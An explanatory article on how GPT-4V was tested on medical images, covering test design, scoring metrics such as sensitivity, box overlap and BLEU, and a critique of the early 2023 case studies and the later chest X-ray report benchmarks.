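# Evaluating GPT-4V on medical images: hand-picked cases and standardised benchmarks

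## GPT-4V and how a medical image test is built

GPT-4V, short for GPT-4 with vision, was a multimodal version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, meaning that it accepted images as well as text. OpenAI released it on 25 September 2023 as part of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Most existing software for reading medical images did only one task. A program trained on labelled chest X-rays to flag pneumonia, for example, could do nothing else. GPT-4V was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not designed for medicine, but subscribers could upload an X-ray, a slice of a CT scan or a photograph of a pathology slide and ask in plain English what was wrong with the patient.

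Researchers began testing GPT-4V on medical images almost immediately. Some chose a few dozen cases and discussed the model's answers one by one, while others ran it on fixed datasets and reported a score. The two approaches can give quite different impressions of the same model because of which inputs it could accept and how each test was designed.

### What the model accepted, and what came after it

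OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and gave the first outside users access in March 2023, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and the company's checks on them. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in documents, using a large collection of text and images, some licensed and some from the internet. It then adjusted the model towards answers that human trainers preferred. The company judged the model unfit for any medical function after medically trained testers received both right and wrong answers to the same question.

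OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), invited users to show the chatbot "one or more images". Plus and Enterprise subscribers got access first, over two weeks, and developers got it later. This order probably influenced the early studies, because a researcher with only a chat window has to upload files by hand, which is manageable for thirty cases but not for thirty thousand. Large runs became practical in November 2023, when OpenAI opened the model to developers through its API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model.

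GPT-4V had to be tested on flat images, but a CT or MRI examination is a stack of slices, often several hundred, that a radiologist scrolls through. Hospitals keep these scans in a format called DICOM, which holds the full range of grey values along with data on the patient and the scanner. ChatGPT's image input takes ordinary pictures instead. Even in 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists only PNG, JPEG and non-animated GIF files, up to 20 megabytes each, and notes that the model does not process metadata. To test GPT-4V on a CT scan, someone therefore had to pick one or a few slices and export them as pictures. By finding the slice that showed the disease, that person had already done part of the radiologist's work.

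OpenAI has replaced its leading model many times since. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, in December of that year. o3 followed in April 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The newest is GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends it for users' hardest projects.

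The limits on input have loosened considerably in that time. As of October 2026, OpenAI's developer guide lists a limit of 1,500 images per request, so a tester can now send a whole CT scan, though still as separate images. By the guide's formula for GPT-6 Astra, 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels would come to about 92,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. But the guide still describes the models as unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans.

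### One radiograph, from selection to score

Whoever builds a medical image test has to choose the items, prepare the images, word the prompt, fix the reference standard (the answer counted as correct), score the model's answers and summarise the scores. An invented example of an item is a chest radiograph of a 24-year-old with a collapsed right lung (pneumothorax). Air has got between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung has shrunk away from the wall. A thin white line marks the edge of the lung, and the area beyond it is dark, with no visible blood vessels.

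The tester may have chosen this radiograph from a textbook because it shows the sign well, or drawn it at random from an emergency department's archive. A random draw brings in small collapses, badly positioned patients and many people with nothing wrong. A published image also carries a risk of leakage, which means that test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. GPT-4V's training data came partly from the internet, where textbook images circulate with their captions.

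How an image is prepared can decide the test result. The tester has to remove any arrow pointing to the lesion and any printed name. An X-ray detector typically records thousands of shades of grey, but an ordinary JPEG holds only 256, so a person or a default setting has to determine which shades are kept. OpenAI's software then shrinks the image. *Vision*, an earlier edition of the company's developer guide, lists two settings. At low detail, the model receives a 512 by 512 pixel version. At high detail, the software first fits the image within a 2,048-pixel square, then reduces it until the shorter side is 768 pixels.

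The high-detail procedure shrinks a radiograph of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels to 768 by 921, leaving less than a tenth of its pixels. If the radiograph covers 35 centimetres from side to side, the width of the patient covered by each pixel grows from 0.14 millimetres to almost half a millimetre. A lung edge half a millimetre wide goes from three or four pixels across to about one. When GPT-4V missed a small pneumothorax, the resizing may have been as much at fault as the model's reading of the image. GPT-6 Astra can receive the same file at full size. OpenAI divides images for that model into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and accepts up to 30,000 of them, and this radiograph needs 7,426.

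The tester then writes the prompt, which can be a request for a free-text report on the radiograph, with no hint of what to look for. The tester can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", or ask for the diagnosis and offer five options, such as pneumothorax, pneumonia, fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and a broken collarbone. The tester must also decide whether to mention that the patient is a tall young man with sudden chest pain, because a medical student could guess the answer from that description without looking at the image.

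A study described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) compared prompt styles for GPT-4V on radiology examination questions. On text-only questions, prompts that asked the model to reason step by step beat three other styles by 6.1 to 8.9 per cent. On questions with images, the researchers found no evidence that any prompt did better than another. Better instructions may help a model apply medical knowledge but do little to help it interpret images, although a lack of evidence for a difference is weak support for that explanation.

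The tester might use the original radiologist's report, the majority view of a panel, or a CT scan from the same day as the reference standard. These can disagree. CT shows small pockets of air that are invisible on a plain radiograph, so a test that uses CT as its standard will count some misses that no human reader of the radiograph could have avoided. Large datasets often use labels that software extracted from written reports, and those labels contain the software's errors as well as the radiologist's.

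Closed formats are simple to score, because a program can compare the model's choice with the answer key. Free-text reports require more judgement. A program that only searches for the word "pneumothorax" will give credit for "no pneumothorax", and a radiologist grading the reports must decide how to score one that names the right disease on the wrong side of the body. Both kinds of test also need a rule for counting refusals. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 50 right and declines the other 20, it scores 50 per cent if refusals count as errors and 62.5 per cent if they are excluded. OpenAI measured refusals and accuracy separately in its own evaluations.

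Test designers must also decide whether to score the rationale, the explanation a model gives for its answer, because an answer key that contains only the diagnosis can't show whether the model misread the image. Dr. Klochko, whose study RSNA was describing, found that GPT-4V tended to reach correct diagnoses from incorrect readings of the image.

### Why the format changes the verdict

Suppose the model writes a report on the invented radiograph that describes a normal heart and clear lungs, missing the pneumothorax. Asked the yes-or-no question about the same image, it answers yes, and given the five options, it picks pneumothorax. A tester who used only the report would conclude that the model cannot detect a collapsed lung, while testers who used either of the other formats would conclude that it can, even though all three marked the answers correctly.

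To write the report, the model has to search the whole image and mention the finding unprompted. The yes-or-no question names the disease, so the model only has to check for that. The five-option question can be answered by elimination. A model that detects no white patch, no fluid, a heart of ordinary size and intact bones can choose pneumothorax without having found the edge of the lung. A tester could prevent this, and make the question much harder, by including alternatives that can imitate a pneumothorax on a radiograph, such as a fold of skin or a large air-filled cyst.

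Guessing adds to the difference. The chance level of a format is the average score of someone who picks answers at random: 50 per cent for a yes-or-no question and 20 per cent for a question with five options. A free-text report has no fixed chance level, because there is no list to pick from. If a model truly recognises the finding in a proportion *p* of the images and guesses evenly among *k* answers in the rest, its expected score is

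expected score = p + (1 − p) / k

With *p* at 0.4, the model scores 70 per cent on yes-or-no questions, 52 per cent on five-option questions and about 40 per cent on free-text reports, where a blind guess rarely helps. Its ability is the same in all three formats. Real models do not guess evenly, and some favour yes. A model that always answers yes will be right about every radiograph that shows a pneumothorax, so the tester also needs radiographs without one to detect this bias.

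### Counting right and wrong answers

Imagine, then, that the tester puts the yes-or-no question to the model for 1,000 radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 60 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

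Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model labels as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels as healthy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = 870 / 1,000 = 87 per cent
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 60 / 100 = 60 per cent
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 810 / 900 = 90 per cent
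- balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = 75 per cent

An accuracy of 87 per cent is lower than that of a program that always answers no. That program gets 900 of the 1,000 right, an accuracy of 90 per cent, but finds no pneumothorax. Its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 100 per cent and its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, which is the chance level. Accuracy depends on how common the disease is in the test set, and balanced accuracy removes that dependence by giving the sick and the healthy equal weight. With more than two possible answers, the usual version averages the share of correct answers within each diagnosis, so a guesser choosing among five diagnoses scores 20 per cent.

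Balanced accuracy treats a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm as equally bad, though few emergency department doctors would. For a single finding, reporting sensitivity and specificity side by side is more informative than combining them into one number.

### Case-based probes and standardised benchmarks

In a case-based probe, researchers show a model a few chosen cases and discuss its answers one by one. A standardised benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so scores can be compared across models. GPT-4V had both kinds of evaluation from the start. In *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), OpenAI directs readers to the model's results on academic tests and exams, and to *The Dawn of LMMs*, a collection of practical observations on the model by Microsoft researchers.

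Hand-picked probes and standardised benchmarks differ on three scales that vary independently. Testers may choose each case by hand or draw cases at random, use anywhere from a handful to many thousands, and have an expert comment on the answers or a program mark them against a key. A team can hand-pick forty teaching cases and mark them against an answer key, or draw 200 radiographs at random and have radiologists comment on every report. A medical journal's picture quiz may have hundreds of items and a strict key, even though an editor chose each item because it was instructive. Calling any of these tests simply a probe or a benchmark leaves out the feature that matters most for interpreting its result.

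A test with more items gives a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model gets 6 of 10 randomly drawn cases right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. With 600 right out of 1,000, it runs from 57 to 63 per cent. Someone guessing at random on ten yes-or-no questions will get seven or more right about one time in six, but on ten five-option questions this happens less than once in a thousand attempts. The confidence intervals assume that cases are drawn at random. They don't apply to hand-picked cases, however many there are, because those cases are not a random sample of a wider group of patients.

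Three criteria apply to any of these designs.

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Choosing the correct answer from five options is good evidence that a model can read a radiograph only if the model could not have worked out the answer from the question's wording or by eliminating the other four.

Coverage is the range of diseases, body parts, patients and imaging modalities (techniques such as X-ray, CT or ultrasound) that a test samples. The 1,000 radiographs in the table give a fairly precise figure for one finding in one modality, but no information about brain scans.

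A test is reproducible if others can repeat it and get the same result. They need the same images, prompts, scoring rule and model, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the developer version of GPT-4V as shut down on 6 December 2024.

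## Hand-picked cases: the 2023 studies of GPT-4V

OpenAI published the first results on medical images itself. Before releasing GPT-4V, the company asked outside experts to look for ways it could fail or cause harm, in an exercise called red teaming. The medically trained experts considered both laypeople seeking advice and professionals with medical education. They got inconsistent answers, as described above, and also found errors about left and right. Radiologists view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the picture shows the patient's left side. GPT-4V could misapply this convention, and OpenAI warns that diagnosing a condition on the wrong side of the body is very dangerous.

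OpenAI judged the model unfit for medical use without reporting how many of its medical answers were right or wrong. The numerical tests in the system card cover areas such as refusals, recognising people in photographs and solving CAPTCHAs, but not medicine. A few bad examples were enough to justify a warning, because a tool that gives two different readings of the same scan is unsafe for patients even if it is usually right. However, those examples gave little indication of how often the model was right.

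Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Dawn of LMMs*, used examples for the opposite purpose, to show what the model could do. The seven Microsoft researchers had access to an early version, and their long report, from the month of GPT-4V's release, consists mainly of selected conversations with it. They doubted that existing benchmarks suited the model, because its image descriptions were more detailed than the datasets' reference captions and because OpenAI had disclosed too little to rule out that the training data included test items. They call their own approach less rigorous and warn that some examples may work only with specially designed prompts. They wanted to record abilities that a user might overlook after a few failed attempts. A success is therefore evidence that GPT-4V could sometimes do a task, but readers do not learn how many attempts failed first.

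A medical professional checked the reports that GPT-4V wrote for six examinations in this collection. Four had the right diagnosis, including a torn meniscus in a knee and a large brain tumour. In a chest CT, the model put a nodule on the left instead of the right and made up its measurements. It also missed an obvious fracture in an X-ray of a hand and wrist. It had found a similar fracture in another wrist, where the prompt described a 32-year-old woman who fell on her outstretched hand while playing basketball. A break at that spot is a typical result of such a fall. The prompt for the missed fracture gave no history, but two images are too few to tell whether that made the difference.

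### Ninety-two cases from Radiopaedia

In October 2023, within weeks of the model's release, Wu, Lei and colleagues published *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?*, which covered much more of medicine. They tested GPT-4V on 92 radiology cases with 266 images, in 17 groups that they call body systems, from the central nervous system to trauma and paediatrics. They also tested it on 20 pathology images, each of a malignant tumour from a different tissue, and asked it to locate organs and abnormalities in images.

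The radiology cases came from Radiopaedia, a website where radiologists share cases and a board of editors reviews them. Wu and colleagues took only cases posted in 2023, to avoid any that might have been in GPT-4V's training data, and typically only those with a completeness rating above 90 per cent. Within each body system they looked for as many imaging modalities as possible. GPT-4V accepted no more than four images at a time, so they generally avoided cases with more. For CT and MRI they used the key slice, which the radiologist who uploaded the case had marked as most relevant to the diagnosis. They also kept the brightness and contrast that the radiologist had set, which gave the model further help.

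The testers typed their questions into the ChatGPT website and opened a new chat for each case, so that nothing carried over from the previous patient. They varied the wording to see whether the answers would change. They used the Radiopaedia description of each case as the reference standard. They coloured correct statements green, uncertain ones yellow and incorrect ones red, and counted a statement as incorrect only if it directly contradicted the reference. They were this lenient because radiologists on the site write about what interests them in a case and leave out most of the normal findings, so a statement missing from the description may still be true. However, the model could therefore invent a detail about an organ that the radiologist had not described and receive no red mark for it.

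### One brain tumour, from prompt to marking

One of the cases is a craniopharyngioma, a benign tumour that grows near the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. The testers uploaded four MRI images and asked for the diagnosis. GPT-4V replied that there seemed to be large masses in the brain, which could be tumours, abscesses or something else that takes up space. This list includes the correct category, but the model did not settle on it. When the testers asked where the mass was, the model chose the cerebellum, at the back of the head. According to the reference, the tumour lies around and above the pituitary and extends up into the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers of the brain, where it causes a severe build-up of fluid (hydrocephalus). When asked whether the mass was solid or cystic, GPT-4V answered that it was both. Wu and colleagues praise this answer, although the reference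 describes a solid mass with dead tissue in it.

They then asked for a report on "these abnormal brain MRIs", so the prompt disclosed that the scans were abnormal. GPT-4V described a bright lesion in the centre of the brain, slightly enlarged ventricles and no significant mass effect (pressure on the surrounding tissue). It reported nothing clearly wrong with the cerebellum, although it had placed the tumour there when asked for its location.

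Under the marking rule, the bright lesion and the hydrocephalus earn credit because both are in the reference. The denial of mass effect is an error, since the reference describes a large mass that blocks the ventricles and flattens the folds of the brain. The sentence about the cerebellum can't count as an error because the reference doesn't mention the cerebellum. Counting coloured phrases gives a mixed result, but a neurosurgeon relying on the report would have read that the ventricles were slightly enlarged when the patient had severe hydrocephalus.

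### What GPT-4V recognised and what it missed

Across the 92 cases, GPT-4V usually identified the imaging modality and the part of the body, though it made mistakes, such as taking a pelvic MRI for a knee. It could often tell whether a slice was axial, coronal or sagittal, and it noticed medical devices such as an implanted nerve stimulator. But Wu and colleagues found it far from good enough at diagnosis. It sometimes declined to give a diagnosis, listed diseases that would fit almost any image of that kind, or was wrong.

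The answers also changed with the question. One CT slice showed extensive bleeding around the brain. GPT-4V identified an abnormally bright area and listed bleeding first among the possible causes when asked for a diagnosis, but it wrote that there were no acute findings when asked for a report on the same image.

Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V relied heavily on the patient's history. Their clearest comparison is an ultrasound of a tumour next to the left testicle. Without a history, the model got one of three observations right. When the testers added that a doctor had felt a mass on the left side of the scrotum, it got two right. But the main addition to the new report was a suspected tumour on the left, which the prompt had nearly stated. The model still missed the fluid around the testicle, which the prompt did not mention.

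The same problem arises with a mammogram showing breast cancer. GPT-4V reported nothing suspicious and, specifically, no distortion of the tissue. When the testers then asked whether there was any sign of distortion in the upper outer quadrant of the left breast, it answered yes. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4V was better at answering questions than at writing reports. That may be true, but the question included the finding and its exact location, and the testers did not ask the same question about a healthy quadrant to check whether the model tended to answer yes.

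Given an ultrasound image of a blood clot in a leg vein, GPT-4V explained the abbreviations and machine settings printed on the screen but did not discuss the clot. A tester who checked only whether the statements were correct might have given this answer a high mark.

The pathology test is the only part of the study with a count of correct diagnoses. The testers first asked for a report without naming the tissue, then named it and asked for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4V recognised all 20 images as tissue samples with the standard pink and purple stain. It diagnosed three tumours correctly, from the bladder, the central nervous system and the mouth, and mistook four others for normal tissue. Its answers on the remaining 13 were vague. Much of what it wrote, such as a description of purple nuclei surrounded by pink cytoplasm, is correct for almost any slide with this stain, so the model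 could have written it without examining the cells.

### Measuring where the model looked

Wu and colleagues tested localisation by asking GPT-4V for the corner coordinates of a box around a target and comparing the box with the target's true position. They used 16 images, nearly all from public datasets. They measured box overlap, usually called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the model's box and the reference region divided by the total area the two cover.

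box overlap = shared area / (model's area + reference area − shared area)

A perfect match scores 1, and two regions that do not overlap score 0. Suppose the reference is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the model draws a square of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The two squares share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the overlap is 0.33. If the model's square is also 50 pixels too low, the overlap drops to 0.14. A given error lowers the score more on small targets; with squares of 400 by 400 pixels, the same shift right and down gives an overlap of 0.62.

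The testers repeated each task until they had at least four boxes. They scored both the best box, to show the most the model could do, and the average of the boxes. Wu and colleagues report a mean overlap of 0.16, about what a box of the right size would score if it were shifted sideways by half its width and vertically by half its height. The values they print for the averaged boxes have a mean of 0.17, and taking the best attempt for each image raises it only to 0.22. Four targets, including a liver tumour, a breast mass and a broken bone in a hand, had zero overlap on every attempt.

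When asked how many kidneys were in a CT slice that contained one, GPT-4V said two. The tester corrected it and asked which kidney it was and where it was. The model correctly said the patient's left, which it had a 50% chance of guessing, but its averaged bounding box overlapped the kidney by only 0.05. Someone who saw only the answer about the side would have thought the model had found the kidney.

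For three targets, Wu and colleagues also flipped or rotated the image and repeated the test.

| Target | Overlap, original image | Overlap, flipped or rotated image |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrum in a spine MRI | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Cerebellum in a brain MRI | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tumour in a brain MRI | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The sacrum is the bone at the base of the spine. In the flipped image it was at the top, but the model still drew its box near the bottom. Wu and colleagues infer that GPT-4V placed its boxes where the sacrum and the cerebellum usually are, regardless of the image. The tumour result fits this explanation, since a tumour has no usual place and the overlap fell less when its image was flipped. The comparison uses only three pairs of images, but it is well designed. The images in each pair differ only in orientation, so the difficulty of the case can't explain the drop.

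### The same kind of report, praised

*Holistic Evaluation of GPT-4V for Biomedical Imaging* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, December 2023) covers 16 categories of imaging, including dental X-rays and microscope images of cells. Liu and colleagues also found GPT-4V good at recognising modality and anatomy but poor at diagnosis and localisation. When they asked it to mark collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, it drew boxes that bore little relation to the true areas and tended towards the right lung. They concluded that the model excelled at writing diagnostic reports, whereas Wu and colleagues had found its reports well structured but incorrect in content.

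It would be odd for a model to diagnose poorly but write excellent diagnostic reports. The images came from large public datasets, one of which has 377,110 chest X-rays, but Liu and colleagues do not explain in their description of the procedure how they chose individual images. For chest X-rays, they print six reports next to the radiologists' originals.

| Radiologist's conclusion | GPT-4V's conclusion |
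|---|---|
| Mildly enlarged heart, mild fluid in the lungs | Enlarged heart, unexplained opacities, no acute lung findings |
| Tiny amounts of fluid around both lungs, a trace within them | Normal |
| Normal | Patchy opacities in both lungs, perhaps an early infection |
| Emphysema | Normal |
| Normal | Normal |
| Normal | Normal |

Of the six patients, GPT-4V was right about two healthy ones and partly right about the one with the enlarged heart. It missed two abnormal cases and reported an abnormality in a third patient who was healthy. A program that called every patient normal would have been right about three of the six.

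The marking scheme helps explain the praise. Liu and colleagues also used green, red and yellow, but they marked a sentence green if it resembled one in the radiologist's report. In the case with fluid around both lungs, the radiologist's report makes seven observations. Five are that the heart, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and the bones are normal, and that there is no pneumonia and no pneumothorax. GPT-4V's report matches all five. It contradicts the other two, the fluid around the lungs and the trace of fluid within them, which make up the radiologist's whole diagnosis. A stock normal report would have earned the same respectable-looking score of five out of seven.

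The choice of cases also affected the results. Nearly all of Wu and colleagues' patients had an abnormality, and the reference descriptions focused on it, so a report that called everything normal would almost always contradict the reference. Liu and colleagues compared the model with full clinical reports, which consist largely of normal findings, and some of their patients were healthy. GPT-4V tended to write normal reports, which therefore received red marks in the first study and green marks in the second. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the model did well because it had learned from images paired with free text, and reports are free text. That could explain the fluent style, but not the missed emphysema. Larger tests on chest X-ray datasets later measured report quality in other ways.

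### Clinicians as judges

In *GPT-4V(ision) Unsuitable for Clinical Care and Education*, Senkaiahliyan, Toma and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4V's answers were safe to use. The Toronto group took images from public websites and told GPT-4V to act as an expert tutor explaining them to a medical student. Two senior surgical residents and a specialist in internal medicine rated all the answers and could see the correct label for each image. A heart-rhythm specialist also rated the answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity), and a dermatologist rated those about photographs of skin conditions.

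In a mixed set of 69 images, the raters found that the model had interpreted 15 correctly and given dangerous advice on 30. The list of images by type adds up to only 63, but some images had several prompts, each rated separately, which may explain the difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters' comfort with letting a medical student learn from the answers averaged 1.8, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 1.6, which would require every rating to be a one or a five. Most answers must therefore have scored at or near the bottom and a minority near the top, so the average describes neither group well.

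The heart-rhythm specialist compared GPT-4V with the automatic interpretation that ECG machines have long printed, a comparison the other studies lack. GPT-4V was not more competent on any of the 24 traces, and nine of its answers contained dangerous advice. On 49 skin photographs, it averaged 3 out of 5 for describing the rash in plain language, 2.5 for describing it in medical terms and 2 for listing possible diagnoses. Scores fell similarly from description to diagnosis in the Shanghai study.

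Showing the raters the correct label kept fluent wrong answers from misleading them. It may also have made them stricter, since a faint abnormality looks obvious to someone who knows it is there. Senkaiahliyan and colleagues had no doctors read the same images without the label, so the difficulty of the set is unknown. They also don't report a measure of agreement between the raters. In their discussion, they note that the model saw single images without patient history, and that they tested it during its first, selective release. By the time they wrote, OpenAI seemed to have added safeguards that kept answers about medical images general and descriptive. Repeating the test a few weeks later might have produced less dangerous advice and more refusals.

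These ratings are compatible with the praise in the *Holistic Evaluation* because the two groups graded different things. A report that describes the heart and bones correctly but misses the disease has mostly correct sentences and a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who follows it may harm the patient. The Toronto questions are the most relevant to decisions about clinical use, although they depend the most on individual judgement. Counting matching sentences is the weakest basis for those decisions.

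### What five cases can show

Wu and colleagues' 92 cases come to five or six per body system. Suppose GPT-4V had diagnosed all five cases in one system correctly. Its true accuracy might still be well below 100 per cent, because a weaker model can have a lucky run. If the true accuracy is *p*, the probability of five correct answers in a row is *p* to the fifth power. The usual 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

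p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A model that answers all five cases correctly could therefore still get 45 per cent of such cases wrong. Raising the lower bound on its accuracy to 90 per cent would take 29 consecutive correct answers, and 99 per cent would take 299. Likewise, a model that fails all five cases could still have a true accuracy of up to 45 per cent.

Even five overstates the number of comparable cases per system, because the cases within a system differ so much. The chest group has one MRI, one X-ray, one ultrasound, one CT and one combination of PET and CT, all showing different conditions. Wu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that, for the central nervous system, GPT-4V did worse on less common modalities, based on four cases with such modalities and two with ordinary MRI. If the model had succeeded on both MRI cases and failed on the other four, chance alone would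 produce that split one time in 15. The actual contrast was weaker, because the model did not name the craniopharyngioma in one MRI case and, in the other, mistook a meningioma, a usually benign tumour, for an aggressive brain cancer.

Like the confidence intervals above, these bounds hold only for randomly drawn cases, and Wu and colleagues' cases were not drawn at random. Radiologists upload cases to Radiopaedia because they are instructive, and the researchers then filtered them by date, completeness, modality and number of images. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Rare diseases probably made the test harder than ordinary hospital work, whereas the chosen slices and good image quality made it easier. The study also included almost no healthy patients, so it could reveal little about false alarms.

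Hand-picked cases are much better at refuting a general claim than at supporting one. If someone claims that GPT-4V reliably notices bleeding in the brain, a single case in which it described an extensive bleed as normal is a serious counterexample, however the testers found the image. For the failure to count, the abnormality must be visible in the image the model received, the reference answer must be right, and the model must have answered rather than declined. The CT slice with the bleed meets these conditions well, since the model pointed out an abnormality when the testers worded the question differently.

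A claim about a rate is harder to refute. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 23 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in five cases, so a single error is weak evidence against the claim. A larger number of failures is stronger evidence. If GPT-4V could diagnose half of all tumours like those in the pathology test, it would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of getting three or fewer out of 20 right. That calculation also assumes random selection, and it counts the 13 vague answers as failures. But the images came from a reference website for pathologists and the testers had named the tissue, so it is hard to argue that the task was unfair.

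Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the bias in their sample, the incomplete reference descriptions and the use of flat slices in place of whole scans. They say they could provide only a qualitative evaluation because they had to upload every image by hand. That is a good reason for testing 92 cases instead of thousands, but they could still have counted how many of the 92 diagnoses were right. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a model that is right a quarter of the time from one that is right half the time.

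## Chest radiograph reports: what datasets showed after the first examples

The *Holistic Evaluation* praised GPT-4V's diagnostic reports based on a few examples, though Wu and colleagues disagreed. Chest X-rays made a larger test of this claim possible, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them with the radiologists' reports. The largest public collection, MIMIC-CXR, has 227,835 reports from one Boston hospital. A tester can ask a model for a report on each examination and have a program compare it with the radiologist's.

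In *A Systematic Evaluation of GPT-4V's Multimodal Capability for Medical Image Analysis*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to move beyond case studies. The Sydney-led group posted the first version in October 2023. They assessed GPT-4V's reports using automatic scores, a radiologist's ratings and discussion of individual cases. They calculated the automatic scores on the official MIMIC-CXR test set of 3,858 samples.

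Liu and colleagues tried four prompts. One asked only for a report with the two usual sections, findings (what the image shows) and impression (what it means). The others added example reports, which were all normal, all abnormal or one of each. The examples could change the diagnosis. After abnormal examples, GPT-4V described abnormalities in a normal radiograph, and after normal examples it called the lungs in an abnormal radiograph normal. The group used the prompt with one of each for the full test because it gave better reports. They print only one normal and one abnormal radiograph, but a model that relied on the image would not change its findings because of other patients' reports.

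### Word overlap and clinical findings

Most automatic scores for reports come from machine translation and image captioning, where they measure how closely a text matches a reference. Suppose a radiologist wrote, "The lungs are clear and there is a small right pneumothorax." Two invented model reports differ by one word:

- Report A: "The lungs are clear and there is right pneumothorax."
- Report B: "The lungs are clear and there is no right pneumothorax."

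BLEU, the best-known word-overlap score, measures what share of the words and phrases in the model's text also occur in the reference. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-4 combines sequences of one to four words:

BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the model's *n*-word sequences that match the reference, and *b* is a penalty applied when the model's text is too short. If the reference has *r* words and the model's text has only *c*, then b = exp(1 − r/c).

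| | Report A (correct) | Report B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 9 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences matched | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences matched | 5 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences matched | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Length penalty *b* | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Report B wrongly states that there is no collapsed lung, but it gets the same BLEU-4 score as the correct report. Its BLEU-1 score is slightly higher because the extra word "no" reduces the length penalty. CIDEr, another common score, gives more weight to words and phrases that are rare in the reference reports. That helps with unusual diagnoses but not with negation, since nearly every chest X-ray report contains the word "no".

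Clinical scores compare findings instead. A program called CheXbert labels each of 14 conditions in a report as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. It should label the pneumothorax as present in report A and absent in report B. Testers then compute precision, the share of reported conditions that are in the reference, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines the two:

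F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model's overall F1 score across 14 conditions also depends on the averaging method. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.6 for fluid around the lungs, which 200 patients have, and 0 for fractures, which five patients have. The macro average gives both conditions equal weight, so it is 0.3. The micro average stays close to 0.6 because it pools the answers for both conditions before calculating F1.

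Newer metrics have a language model compare the two reports. One of them is GREEN, which *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) defines as

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

By this formula, the report in the *Holistic Evaluation* that missed the fluid around both lungs would score 0.71 if the judging model counted the report's five normal observations as matches and its two contradictions as significant errors.

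The mix of patients can therefore raise or lower a GREEN score considerably. In *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4V on several datasets. The model scored 0.65 on IU X-Ray, a collection from Indiana in which most patients are healthy, but 0.16 on MIMIC-CXR. Reporting styles also differ between hospitals, but the share of normal cases probably explains much of the gap.

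One check is to score a report produced without using the image. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes three such baselines: a constant normal report, the most common report in the training data and a random one. *RadMatch* (2026) compares ten models with a fixed template by counting errors. On IU X-Ray, no model was statistically better than the template. The template ranked last on F1 for condition labels wherever the study computed it, which makes sense because a report that never names a disease has no recall.

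Clinical scores can still depend on wording. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe an image of an oesophageal stent that had moved out of place. Their own finding-based score accepted an answer with the word "migrated" but rejected an equally correct and more informative one, which said the stent had slipped out of position and now lay in the stomach.

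### Automatic scores against a radiologist's ratings

On the MIMIC-CXR test set, GPT-4V matched the original reports fairly well in single words but poorly in longer phrases. Liu and colleagues compared it with general captioning methods and with models built for radiology reports. The table shows the oldest captioning method and the best report model.

| Score | GPT-4V | Show-Tell (captioning, 2015) | METransformer (radiology reports, 2023) |
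|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.386 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| CIDEr | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.362 |

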